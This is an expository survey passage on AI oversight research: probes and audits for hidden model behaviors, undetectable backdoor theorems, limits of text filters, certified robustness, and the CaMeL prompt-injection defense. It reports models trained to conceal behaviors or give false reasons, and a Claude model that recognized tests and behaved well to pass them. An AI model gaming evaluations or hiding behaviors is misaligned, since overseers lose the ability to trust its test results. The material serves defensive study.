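### Does looking inside improve predictions?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such explanations help by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of an input's ten fields. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields included whether anyone was logging its actions. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some trials, it also got the results of one tool for examining the model's internals.

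Zhong and colleagues trained some models to give the true reasons for their decisions, some to give false reasons and some to give none. When a model gave true reasons, questioning the model worked at least as well as any of the tools that examine its internals. When it gave false reasons or none, the best of these tools raised the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The best tools use gradients to estimate how much each field affects the decision.

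Several better-known methods gave no reliable benefit. They included sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to label. These methods seemed to reveal mostly which fields were in the input and what they contained, rather than which fields affected the decision. An automated search through 78 more experiments found only small improvements.

A filter that outputs only a score is like the models that produced no reasons, so its designers might gain a few points from the right tool. But they would be looking for something much more complicated than a rule with four fields.

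In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 56 larger models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that used another language model to write many different openings for the target model to continue. This tool did not examine the target model's internals.

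Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed to use the right evidence after a tool had found it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might use the same tools more effectively.

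Both experiments used behaviors that researchers had deliberately put into the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. A filter's blind spots arise naturally, and nobody has a list of them to check a tool against.

### Probes that work without an explanation

Researchers have made better use of a model's internals by training a probe on them without trying to work out what the probe has learned. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the AI's last reply contradicted something it had good reason to believe. They used these to train probes, then tested whether the probes could detect an AI agent secretly working on a task its user had not asked for. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did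 you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

One study measured how often a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad action a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Its probes did so 98.7% of the time in one set of tests and 98.0% in another. The best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost far more to run. The probes' lead is small, and one of the comparisons left out commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 because those monitors blocked too many requests.

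The probes also caught lies that a monitor reading only text could not catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, in transcripts that looked the same. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

None of this required anyone to explain the probe. The one that told the two denials apart was a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, so people can't simply read its rule. More complicated probes also did better when Kramár and colleagues screened requests for help with cyberattacks. On an error score that counts wrongly flagging ordinary users most heavily, a simple linear probe scored 6.18%, while a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, scored 2.53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, at 2.04%, but cost more than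 10,000 times as much to run.

Designers might accept a less accurate probe if they could interpret it and it detected unfamiliar attacks better. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a classifier built on interpretable features from sparse autoencoders would do better on new kinds of input, but it mostly did not. This is one of the few direct tests of whether understanding makes a classifier more dependable. The result is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against the value of understanding in general, because people understood the features only roughly.

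The lack of an explanation is still a problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even a monitor with a nearly perfect score of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. It may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test data, as the pneumonia model did with its X-ray machine.

### Nanda's argument and the replies to it

Amodei hoped that developers who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks. Nanda (2025), who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded to such hopes in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had once shared them, reasoning that a deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its internal workings.

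Nanda now thinks that people who make this argument notice the flaws in ordinary tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to compare the results with. The tools also can't prove that something is absent, so researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it. Nanda doubts that either ordinary tests or interpretability will be highly reliable for AI much smarter than people, though he says breakthroughs or large numbers of AI researchers could change this. He would use both, because each may catch problems that the other misses.

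One reader suggested in reply that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain.

A stronger reply is that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, only someone who looks inside can tell them apart. The two identical denials in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment are a small example. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations linked to recognizing tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding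 of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the test result was wrong.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of it. A commenter objected that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that the details left out might be the ones that show the explanation is wrong.

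Gao's point applies to filters such as auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic had to retest to learn what an update had made worse. Nanda's argument applies less directly, because he is mainly concerned with AI that might hide its intentions, which a filter has no reason to do. But his point about proving a negative still holds, because a filter may have blind spots that no tool has found.

### A proof without an explanation

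Mathematicians can rule out some failures without knowing how a model works. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to do this for any image classifier that still works well on noisy images. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common label as the answer.

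Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

To find the size of a change, square the change to each number in the image, add up the squares and take the square root. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then

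R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around an image mostly overlaps the cloud around a slightly changed version. A classifier that answers A on 99% of the old cloud must therefore also answer A on much of the new one. In this example, a change of size 0.5 cannot reduce A's share below about 91%, whatever classifier the defender uses. The change would have to reach 1.16 before A's share could fall to 50% and B could tie with A.

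Defenders can't calculate pA exactly, so they estimate it by running the classifier on thousands of noisy copies. These test results are easier to trust than a filter's because the defender chooses the noise, which makes the sample fair, and the theorem covers any attack within the limit.

That limit is very tight. A standard ImageNet image contains about 150,000 color values between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly could alter each value by only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave correct answers that were guaranteed against changes smaller than 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet images. If the classifier mislabels the original image, the guarantee only means that small changes will not correct the label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports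 that later researchers also found negative results for the method.

People who attack chatbot filters usually reword a request, translate it or put it inside a story, rather than make small numerical changes to the input. A guarantee about small numerical changes does not cover these attacks, because two messages can mean the same thing and share no words.

In 2023 Kumar and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for text, which checks a message several times with different parts erased. If the filter catches a harmful request sent alone, the method guarantees that it will also catch the request when an attacker adds text to the end, up to a set length. The guarantee does not require anyone to know how the filter works, but it does not apply if the attacker rewrites the request.

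### Proofs that use an explanation

Randomized smoothing gives a proof without explaining how the model works. ARC partly explained its 432-weight model but had no proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use explanations of how models work to prove how well they perform. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a model is by trying them all.

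Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models do the task. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the model copies it to the output. They used different amounts of this explanation to write shorter proofs:

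| Proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **Try every input** | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| **Split the model into its main parts** | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| **Use much more of the explanation** | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| **The same, without one step that relies on the explanation** | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show that more understanding can also improve the guarantee for the same amount of work.

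But the strongest guarantee came from the proof that required no understanding of the model. The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof must allow for these combining in the worst possible way, even though their real effect is usually tiny. In one proof, the worst-case error was so much larger than the actual error that the guarantee was useless. Gross and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to using the method on larger models.

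*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used such proofs to grade explanations of small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had led to no useful guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to find the parts of an image model responsible for a behavior and prove that they agree with the whole model across a range of inputs.

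A proof for a chatbot filter would be much harder. Nobody could try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible messages of just ten tokens. The proof would also need a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "harmful". Even a successful proof of this kind would guarantee only the filter's average accuracy on a stated range of messages, so an attacker could still look for messages that the filter gets wrong.

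### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some theorems limit what anyone could learn by examining a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier a customer pays them to train. A customer who can only send inputs and see answers has no realistic chance of finding an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the unaltered one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and much of the internet already depends on them.

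For certain simpler ways of training a model, "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. This proof also relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

The trainer activates the backdoor with a secret key. Kerckhoffs's principle favors the attacker here, because only the key holder can use the backdoor even if everyone knows the method.

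These theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but not that anyone has planted one in a commercial filter. The stronger theorem does not cover large language models, and neither theorem covers accidental blind spots. A company that buys a filter should still take the theorems seriously, because they mean that a thorough inspection cannot always replace trust in whoever trained it.

Less sophisticated backdoors may be easier to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can expose hidden behaviors, even if investigators do not know what triggers them. The method worked in controlled settings, and this result doesn't contradict theorems about backdoors designed to withstand every efficient test.

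A defender can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). In a simplified example, the right answers follow a linear rule f, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender picks r at random, asks the model for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. The defender never gives the model x itself, which might be the attacker's trigger.

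This method works without looking inside the model, but it relies on the right answers having a simple mathematical structure, and nobody has found one that separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

### Limits on filters that read only text

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves limits that apply even to filters nobody has tampered with. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models that no efficient filter on requests can protect, because an attacker can write harmful requests that the model can interpret but that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem concerns filters with less computing power than the model they guard. Companies want such filters because they are cheap to run. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which no efficient filter on the model's answers can work.

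Understanding the filter would not be enough to make it secure, because the theorems apply equally to handwritten rules.

The theorems do not give a failure rate for any real filter, and they show only that some language models have this problem. They also assume the filter has access only to the text going in or out, so they do not rule out a good probe, which reads the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot leave a model's judgment to a separate filter, which is a reason to prefer safeguards that use the model's own processing. However, the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini did little to stop adaptive attacks.

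### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers think developers of the most dangerous systems should have to prove that they are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and want at least equally strict ones for AI that could do as much damage. Their proposal has three parts:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
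- **A safety specification**, which defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

People would need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI itself. They would also need to trust the verifier, which can be much simpler than the AI.

Critics think the world model is the weak point. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description and not to the physical world. For example, nobody has described the human body accurately enough to prove that a new molecule will not harm anyone. Similarly, a proof about the encryption algorithm AES does not cover the product that uses it.

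The proposal looks more promising for narrow tasks with clear rules, such as keeping a machine's temperature within limits, than for a chatbot filter. To prove that a filter stops people from getting help with chemical weapons, someone would have to describe what a person could do with every possible answer. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that their research directions could plausibly produce such guarantees. In the meantime, developers can limit what an AI system can do, since those limits are much easier to define precisely than harm is.

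### Guarantees in the code around the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that takes this approach. It is designed on the assumption that attackers can fool the language model, and it relies on ordinary software to limit the damage.

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot take any actions. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against written rules.

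Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. An attacker who has altered the email can change the address, but cannot add a new step, such as deleting files, because the system writes the program before it reads the email. If the rules allow the report to go only to colleagues, the software will not send it to an outside address. These protections do not depend on detecting the attack, so new wording does not help the attacker.

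People can check this guarantee by reading the software and the rules, as Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, without understanding either language model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for businesses that cannot retrain their models but need to control how those models use untrusted data. It also finds that checking can be difficult, because the programs use a restricted form of Python and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

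In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It handles requests such as "do whatever this email asks" poorly, because nobody can plan the steps before reading the email. An attacker can still make the assistant give a false summary of a document, since that requires no forbidden action.

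For the same reason, CaMeL cannot replace a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The danger is in the information the answer gives the user, and nobody knows how to write a simple rule that recognizes dangerous information.

Somebody also has to write and update CaMeL's rules. Rules that are too loose allow harmful actions. If they are too strict, the software keeps asking the user for permission, and the user may stop reading the requests, as many users of Claude Code probably have.
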